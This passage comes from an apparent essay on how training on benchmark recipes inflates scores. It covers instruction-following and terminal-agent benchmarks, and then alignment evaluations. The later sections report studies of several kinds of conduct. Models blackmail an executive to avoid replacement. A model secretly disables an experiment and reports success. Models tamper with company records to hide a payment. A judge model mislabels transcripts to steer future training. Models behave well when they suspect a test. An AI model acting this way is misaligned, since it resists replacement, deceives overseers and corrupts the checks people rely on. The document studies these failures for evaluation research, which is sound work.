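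This is still only an approximation, because a benchmark's average score moves less in log-odds when its items vary a lot in difficulty, as IFBench's do. Before training, the model met 45% of the counting constraints and 7% of those about words. The difference between the two log-odds gains is about 0.16, with a standard error from sampling of about 0.26 if the four scores are independent. The result is therefore good evidence that training helped with new constraints, and it doesn't clearly show that training helped less with them than with the old ones.

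Another of the paper's comparisons gives the same verdict on all three scales. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same prompts and constraints using either DPO or reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
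| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Reinforcement learning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning beat DPO by 9 or 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. With 300 prompts, gains that small could be due to chance. Someone who chose between the methods by IFEval alone would expect a much bigger improvement on new constraints than the models achieved.

Pyatkin and colleagues also make the broader claim that most leading models overfit to IFEval. Their evidence is that models with high IFEval scores do much worse on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. This gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench, and that difficulty could also explain the lower scores. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with models that weren't trained on IFEval's templates.

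However, difficulty can't explain why models rank differently on IFEval and IFBench. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model to reason before answering, it scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench. The Tülu model scored 4 points higher on IFEval and almost 10 points lower on IFBench. Reasoning may explain the higher IFBench score. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training models to reason about instructions also produced consistent gains on IFBench across model sizes and families. It attributes the gains to the reasoning and the variety of its training instructions.

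### Following the constraint and neglecting the task

Training made the Tülu model worse in ways that IFEval and IFBench don't measure. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 rated the model's responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher ratings to the responses from before training. One prompt asked for the best price for potted flowers and required certain keywords. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never worked out the price.

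IFBench's recipe is therefore only partly held out. Its constraints and prompts are new, but its grader, like IFEval's, doesn't check whether the response does the task. A model that learns to abandon the task whenever it conflicts with a constraint can score higher on both benchmarks, and the gain on IFBench will look like transfer.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reward model's score to the reward. A response that met its constraints earned an extra point if the reward model rated it highly and lost half a point if not.

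| Tülu DPO model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with the checking programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the damage on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Much of the original gain may have come from neglecting the task. But the two runs used different training settings, which could account for part of the difference.

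In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) got better results with a reward that included a judge from the start. They created VerInstruct, the dataset of 22,000 prompts that Weng and colleagues later drew on. A program checks constraints on length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges those on style and content. The reward is the average of the two scores. Training with this reward raised an earlier version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval gain is consistent with the fall in the other experiment, because this model started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

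Peng and colleagues also trained a copy using only the program. Its IFEval score rose to 74.7%, but on CFBench, which has a wider range of constraints, it fell from 63% to 59%. The copy trained with both kinds of check reached 72%. An evaluator who looked only at IFEval would have seen an improvement in both copies. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, since about 78% of the constraints in VerInstruct were ones that only the judge could check, and the first copy got no reward for meeting them. (*VERIF* also reports results on something called IFBench, which is an unrelated set of preference pairs.)

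### A test set and a training set from one pipeline

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LIFT-Bench, a benchmark whose score depends mostly on what the response contains. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline and separate constraints for individual sections. For example, the history section of a document about the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. Programs check the first two requirements, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges the third.

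The researchers published 784 test tasks, 34,258 training tasks (LIFT-Train) and the pipeline that makes both. The two sets cover different topics, but the same model wrote the outlines and constraints for both, and training uses the benchmark's score, unchanged, as the reward. The test tasks are therefore new items made with the training recipe, so they can't show whether a model has overfit to that recipe.

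For that, one needs other benchmarks. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train and tested them on five:

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
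| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

LIFT-Train raised the small model's score by 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and by about a point or less everywhere else. The model's LIFT-Bench score of 82.2 is close to the 83.2 that Claude Fable 5 averages over the same ten groups of tasks, and slightly above GLM-5.3's 81.1. The two large models may not have been trained on data from this recipe, so their scores are much better evidence of their general ability to follow instructions.

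The 39.9 points may not all be overfitting. A model could get much better at drafting to an outline but gain little on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, because neither tests that skill. A closer held-out test would use the same kind of task but come from another team's pipeline. Goldstein and colleagues varied one part of the recipe, the template, in a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B. Training only on tasks with outlines raised the model's score on tasks without them from 60.4 to 80.5. That is about two-thirds of the gain from training on both kinds, which raised the score to 89.6.

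The judge stayed the same throughout, and it is lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had marked as failures. A model trained on its verdicts could learn to produce the kinds of failures the judge tends to accept, and the benchmark would score those responses as following instructions.

The IFTrain column changes how to interpret the earlier IFBench results. Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFBench as out-of-domain for a model trained on IFTrain because the two sets share no constraints, while Goldstein and colleagues treat it as in-distribution because the constraints are of the same kind. Both descriptions are fair, since the model learned something that carried over to 58 new constraints but did slightly worse on two benchmarks built in other ways.

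The median length of its responses on a validation set also fell, from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, when the model was already earning the maximum reward, and to 18 after 390. Some responses contained little more than the required words. Goldstein and colleagues saw no such collapse with LIFT-Train, even when they used only the tasks without outlines, which most resemble IFTrain's. They attribute this to the content requirements in the reward.

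### Training environments modelled on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

The recipes behind benchmarks for AI agents have also been reused to make training data. SWE-bench gives an agent a software project and a real bug report from GitHub, then uses tests to check whether the agent fixed the bug. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks on the command line. Each task comes with instructions, a working environment, a reference solution and tests. These tasks can be used for training unchanged because the tests provide the reward.

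SWE-smith (2025) contains about 59,000 bug-fixing tasks made from existing code projects. SWE-Gym (2024), SWE-Universe and SERA (both 2026) also supply software-engineering data for training agents. There are now many training sets for command-line tasks as well, and *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing ones with its own, TMax-13K.

TMax-13K has 13,565 tasks. Its pipeline picks a value for each of nine attributes, including subject, skills, imagined user and difficulty, and Gemini 3 Pro then writes the instructions, files and tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 14,601 tasks from the first version and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% gave away the answer. It repaired most of these, and the researchers dropped the rest. Training Qwen 3.5 9B on the repaired tasks instead of the originals raised its score on Terminal-Bench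 Lite, an easier companion to Terminal-Bench, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

### What the overlap checks covered

Ivison and colleagues searched seven training sets for runs of 13 words that also appear in Terminal-Bench 2.0 or Terminal-Bench Lite. Six sets, including TMax-13K and SWE-smith, had no matches. In the seventh, TerminalTraj, 0.5% of the tasks matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.2% matched the Lite version. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped, since a model trained on TerminalTraj scored 15.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, down from 20.5% before training.

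The search covered only the task descriptions, so it could miss tasks that are worded differently but share files, tests or a solution. It also left out SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-smith targets, so the clean result for SWE-smith does not rule out overlap with SWE-bench.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, checked their data more thoroughly. They built 1,535 long tasks in Terminal-Bench's format and compared each description with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks:

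1. They looked for identical descriptions and for shared runs of 13 or 14 words, and found none.
2. They picked out the most similar pairs using several measures of shared vocabulary, short phrases and formulas.
3. A language model read both descriptions in each of the resulting 190 pairs and compared their goals, starting conditions, data and requirements. It judged none of the pairs contaminated.

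This check could catch a reworded task. But under its instructions, shared tools, subject knowledge or common ways of working did not count as contamination, so new tasks made with a benchmark's recipe would pass.

### Gains on tests built another way

The comparison of training sets by Ivison and colleagues says more about recipe overfitting than their overlap search does. They trained copies of Qwen 3.5 9B with the same method on different tasks:

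| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| SWE-smith | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| TMax pipeline, with Qwen 3.5 9B as the generator | 62.0 | 27.3 |
| TMax-13K | 65.6 | 29.6 |

SWE-smith is almost entirely software engineering and was designed around the other benchmark, yet training on it produced a gain two-thirds as large as TMax-13K's on Terminal-Bench Lite and three-quarters as large on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of the improvement evidently didn't require tasks that resemble Terminal-Bench's. It didn't require Gemini's style either, since a smaller set of about 3,100 tasks written by the model itself worked nearly as well (third row). The scores on Terminal-Bench Lite are probably a little high for every trained model, because the researchers used that test to choose which version of each model to report.

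After training on TMax-13K, the model's score also rose on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, from 46.2% to 55.3%, the same 9.1-point gain as on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because the model had learned to use the terminal for geometry.

Some of the gain depended on the harness, the software through which an agent issues commands and sees the results. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the trained model gained 16.2 points with the harness it had trained on, and between 8.2 and 13.7 points with three others. The SWE-bench and AIME results come from runs with the training harness, so they may include some of this advantage. The method also did little for a stronger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which went from 43.6% to 43.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

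Zou and colleagues report broad gains for a model of the same size, Qwen3.5-27B, which they trained on 2,852 recorded attempts at their tasks by DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| VitaBench (services such as travel and delivery) | 20.5 | 31.8 | 11.3 | 0.6 |
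| AutomationBench (office automation) | 5.5 | 17.2 | 11.7 | 1.3 |

In log-odds, the model gained at least as much on the two benchmarks that don't use Terminal-Bench's format as on Terminal-Bench. If the training had mainly taught it Terminal-Bench's recipe, its gain on Terminal-Bench should have been clearly larger than the other two. The estimate of that gain is rough, since Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks and each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

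The tasks may account for only part of the improvement. The model learned by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it might have learned many of the same habits, such as checking results and revising a failed plan, from DeepSeek's attempts at other tasks. Training another copy on the same number of DeepSeek's attempts at unrelated tasks would show how much the Terminal-Bench format contributed.

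## Alignment evaluations used as templates for training data

If an agent has overfit to Terminal-Bench's recipe, its users soon find that it is worse at command-line work than its score suggested. An alignment evaluation tests for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving or sabotaging the people a model works for, and developers treat a low rate of it as evidence that the model is safe to release. If they have trained the model on scenarios like the test's, the rate can fall while the underlying tendency remains, and ordinary use may not reveal that tendency until it has harmed someone.

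Training models on scenarios like an evaluation's can make a pass more misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous fault, and the evaluation flags 90% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. A model that passes has about a 10% chance of being faulty. Now suppose developers train every model on scenarios like the evaluation's. This fixes a fifth of the faulty models and teaches most of the rest to behave well in such scenarios, so the evaluation flags only 10% of the models that are still faulty. It still flags 5% of the sound ones. Fewer models are faulty than before, but a model that passes now has a 39% chance of being faulty.

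### Scenarios built to tempt a model

In 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model choosing a harmful action on its own while working as an agent. In the best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that handles a fictional company's email and has been told to promote American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is abandoning this goal, that an executive called Kyle plans to replace Alex that day, and that Kyle is having an affair. Other details suggest that only blackmail would work. For instance, the chief executive is unreachable, and colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind.

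Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. No model misbehaved in control runs that had no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. Anthropic released its code, so anyone can follow the recipe. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because they give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

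### Training against the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools, so it had not taught the models how to behave as agents. In the central experiments, they further trained Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the blackmail, sabotage and framing evaluations.

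They began with the most direct approach:

1. Have Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the evaluation's, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.
2. Have Claude respond to them.
3. Use a language model as a judge to keep only the transcripts where Claude resisted the temptation.
4. Train Sonnet 4 on those transcripts.

Training on about 10,000 transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though all of them showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test. Filtering with Anthropic's reward model instead of the judge was even less effective. The researchers suspect this reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

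They then improved the responses by adding a passage to Claude's instructions while it wrote them, such as a statement that it strongly opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted this passage before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while earlier ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

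| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sonnet 4 as released) | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

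Measured by these evaluations alone, training on 85 million tokens of honeypots like those in the test almost solved the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures from an automated audit, which covers a much broader range of behaviour. In the terms used earlier for splitting a gain, most of the improvement was specific to the recipe. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

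### Advice to users worked as well

The last row of the table comes from a quite different training set, "difficult advice", in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but leaves the limit to the people responsible for the grid. Nobody threatens to replace Claude, and it has no opportunity to do anything drastic.

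This set matched the largest honeypot set's result using about a twenty-eighth as much data. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broad audit, so the improvement carried over to other situations.

The advice data may have worked better because it was less like the test, but the two datasets also differed in how Claude wrote the responses. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the honeypot responses. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would show how much of the advantage came from the type of scenario.

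The three evaluations were also not completely independent of the advice data, because the researchers started the pipeline for that data with a summary of the behaviour they wanted to remove, and they tried many versions of their datasets. The broad audit result is therefore better evidence than the 1% figure.

Other training data unlike the test also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results weaken the case for training on data modelled on the test, because developers can improve the behaviour in other ways and keep the evaluation as a check.

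Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix. They see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure, which training on blackmail scenarios would probably leave in place. But a developer doesn't always know in advance how broad a fault is. A jailbreak that seems unique may work because the model is vulnerable to a family of similar tricks, and blocking one would not show that the others fail.

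### Sonnet 4.5 and its successors

Anthropic used data of this kind to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in two of about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment suite, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. With so many prompts, the sampling error is tiny, but the prompts are variations on a few basic scenarios, so the result gives little information about other situations.

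According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations unlike its training data. Those later models did not train on the honeypot scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test's pattern and had a nearly perfect score, so its misbehavior elsewhere fits the worry that such scores give false reassurance.

But the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause of the better behaviour. Anthropic had also improved its training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards by the time it trained the later models, and Opus models are larger than Sonnet models. The comparison also doesn't show that the honeypot data did harm. Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the system card's broad measure of misaligned behaviour, so it had improved in general, probably because of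 other training. Training two copies of Sonnet 4.5, one with the honeypot data and one without, would isolate the data's effect. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are the closest available to that test, so they are better evidence than the comparison of released models.

The evaluation soon lost much of its value to Anthropic. The company chose not to report full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model's outputs often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the blogger Willison. Anthropic still reports the evaluation in the system card for Opus 4.5 but no longer uses it as its main evidence on agentic misalignment.

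### Whether the training teaches models to recognise tests

Training on honeypots could also hide a fault by teaching a model that such situations are tests. The model might then behave well only when it identifies a situation as a likely test. None of the studies and system cards discussed here shows that training on scenario templates makes models better at recognising tests, but there is some reason to suspect that it does.

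Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses to 100 honeypots, which closely resembled scenarios from its training. Such remarks became more common as training went on. Anthropic expects that the remarks are related to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviour broadly similar to some of the behaviour it tests for, but it does not claim to know the cause.

Training seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to mention that it might be in a test, but no better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 brought up testing unprompted in 16.6% of outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models.

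Opus 4.5 is further evidence that honeypot data can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic left all honeypot-like prompts out of its training, along with some other data it suspected of encouraging talk of tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version mentioned testing in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, but was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects this was partly because it taught the model to think about the motives behind users' requests. If so, training that avoids a test's scenarios can still make a model more suspicious of them.

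The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from a project that trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the project used separate environments for training and testing, so it is only indirect evidence about training on a test's own template. Scheming fell about 30-fold, and the models became more aware of their situation during training. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* attributes part of the improvement to the models' awareness of being tested. But the training scenarios may not have caused the rise in awareness, since Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, expects such awareness in any model trained with modern reinforcement learning.

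Anthropic also tested how much Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with tests or fiction, and suppressed them one at a time while it responded to the 100 honeypots. Its misbehaviour rate rose from zero to at most 8–9%, still below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. Suppressing random patterns produced no misbehaviour. On the framing scenarios, the rate stayed at zero whichever patterns they suppressed. Recognising tests therefore probably accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement but not all of it. The estimate is rough, because interfering with a model's internal activity can also impair its reasoning.

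### New scenarios in summer 2026

A developer who no longer trusts an evaluation can look for faults in situations it doesn't cover. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did this with Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and software that another model deals with. They wrote new scenarios, read the resulting transcripts for serious failures, and then ran several of the scenarios 20 times on each model. They describe four kinds of failure:

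- **Sabotage.** An agent at an AI lab objects to an experiment that it believes would stop another model from withdrawing consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment and reported that it had succeeded.
- **Fraud.** The founder of a failing startup asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to the founder from investors. GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records.
- **Mislabelling.** A model that grades transcripts gives a false label to influence how a developer will train future models.
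- **Coaching a whistleblower.** Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders about a misleading safety claim, so it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped to word a public question.

The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended in the clearest form of each failure, for three of the scenarios and selected models.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
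|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the original agentic misalignment evaluations was accurate for those scenarios but did not predict its behavior in this one, where it interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs. It told the team each time, which is much less serious than blackmail, but it still overrode a decision that people had made.

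The counts don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and refined each scenario against particular models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the sabotage case. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%. The researchers chose their main examples from transcripts where the model didn't mention a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so. They cite other Anthropic work in which suppressing signs of test awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate on the original blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%.

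The results also can't show how training on honeypots affects a model, because Opus 4.5 was not trained on them, and Lynch and colleagues give no results on the new scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were. The failures are evidence that the original evaluation was too narrow, which would have been true even if nobody had trained on its pattern. Testing Sonnet 4.5 on the new scenarios would be useful, though it would have the same confounds as the earlier comparison with later models.

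The mislabelling result is directly relevant to how developers make training data. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The right answer was always no. When told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage such behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of calls. When told this about "compliant" transcripts instead, it was wrong in 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the first figure to 6.7%, but 75.6% of responses then had no valid label, mostly because the model declined to give one.

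Other developers' models made far fewer errors, but the comparison favours those models because the transcripts all concerned refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. In the first experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, a language-model judge also chose which transcripts to keep. If a judge with this kind of bias both filters the training set and scores the evaluation, the trained model can learn the judge's errors and then score well for repeating them.

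## Deciding what a score is worth after the recipe has been trained on

Anthropic could check its low misbehaviour rates against a much broader audit, but most people who judge a score have no such second measurement. They can treat the score in three main ways. They can regard training on the recipe as ordinary teaching, so that the score stands if the skill transfers. They can accept each model's score but distrust comparisons between models, because some had more practice than others. Or they can decide that the benchmark no longer works as a measure, and keep it only for training and for catching regressions (losses of ability).

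### Practice as ordinary teaching

Benchmark makers choose tasks that they want models to do well. If a model is bad at ignoring irrelevant numbers, the obvious remedy is to train it on problems that contain them. This training doesn't discredit the resulting skill, just as doing thousands of exercises doesn't discredit a student's arithmetic. SNLI and similar benchmarks even include training sets.

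A ban on such practice would also be hard to define, because developers can train on ordinary web text that they chose with the tests in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares 10 million web documents with more than 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to find similar documents in a pool over a thousand times larger. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, scoring about 0.5 where identical texts score 1.

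The argument from teaching holds only if the developer can show transfer. In the invented baker results, only 6 of the 25 points gained carried over to the held-out recipe, so a claim about the wider skill should use a score of about 66, not 85. A user whose problems all follow the baker recipe can expect about 82, the score on fresh items, whether or not the gain transfers.

### When some models have had more practice

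Even if every model's gain is real, a ranking can mislead. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training. This includes making data with a benchmark's recipe, adding instruction data to pretraining, and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores. They consider the practice legitimate and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

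The researchers tested 56 base models (models without chat training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

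Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. On both benchmarks θ became small and statistically insignificant. Models moved in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places.

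Changing the format of two other benchmarks gave more direct evidence that practice explained the lead. ARC and HellaSwag normally test which answer a model finds most probable, without listing the options, and newer models had no significant lead on them. The newer models gained a large lead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in MMLU's style, and their lead on MMLU disappeared when it was scored without listing the options. Memory of test questions is unlikely to explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

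The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems can teach both mathematics and a format. If they taught mathematics, the newer models' lead reflected a real skill, even though the experiment shows that the lead was easy to reproduce in older models. A user who wanted a model to solve school problems without further training would have been right to prefer a newer one.

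### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that had training data. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples. They then ranked each benchmark's copies on its test set.

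They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

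Some of this agreement may be weak evidence about skills. The models differ up to 200-fold in size, and the main factor behind the adjusted scores rises with pretraining compute, so the benchmarks may agree largely because bigger models score higher on all of them. That is little help when choosing between two models of similar size.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they ranked base models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. These rankings, made before any fine-tuning, agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78). The later rankings therefore reflect something the models already had before fine-tuning.

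Equal practice could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which developers can raise their scores with benchmark-specific training. If a higher rank is worth more to developers than the effort of overtaking the next model, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a state where no developer gains by changing only its own effort), so some developer always has a reason to train more. Practice has diminishing returns, so overtaking takes more effort once the evaluator has trained every model.

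Researchers estimated how many extra training steps it would take to change the ranking of Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Without equal practice, 18 steps would be enough. After 3,000 steps of practice for every model, it would take 384,668. The second figure extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond the data, so it is reliable only as a sign that equal practice makes the ranking harder to change.

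### What equal practice leaves open

The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that each model has a single underlying ability, and that when two models have had equal practice, the one with more ability always scores higher. This amounts to assuming that the benchmark measures the right thing from the start, which may not be true of the baker benchmark. If an evaluator gives every model the same 5,000 baker problems to practise on, they may all learn to skip the sentence before the question, and the scores will then fairly rank how well they skip it.

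Zhang and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because they tested each trained copy only on the benchmark it was trained for. Their results show that models that learn one benchmark well tend to learn others well too, but not whether training for one benchmark helps on another. An evaluator can address both questions by training every model on the same data and then testing it on a benchmark made with a held-out recipe.

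The choice of practice data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave a small Qwen mathematics model 1,000 practice examples from one of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% with the dataset. They propose a method that needs no separate training set:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one example with a known answer.
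2. Let it answer each test question many times, without showing it the right answers.
3. Reward it for giving its own most common answer.

Developers had reported that fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After this practice, the lead almost vanished. Part of the reported lead may come from differences in testing, since those scores came from the developers' own papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its advantage, so the method does not make all models look equal. In a trial on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on separate examples. Wang and Heckel caution that it doesn't suit programming, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

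All these methods require changing the model's weights, which some commercial providers don't easily allow. Zhang and colleagues' method measures a model's potential, which they distinguish from its performance as released. Like inoculation by fine-tuning, it shows what a model can learn to do. A company that plans to adapt a model needs to know this, but one that will use it unchanged needs the ordinary score.

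### Why choosing between models does less damage

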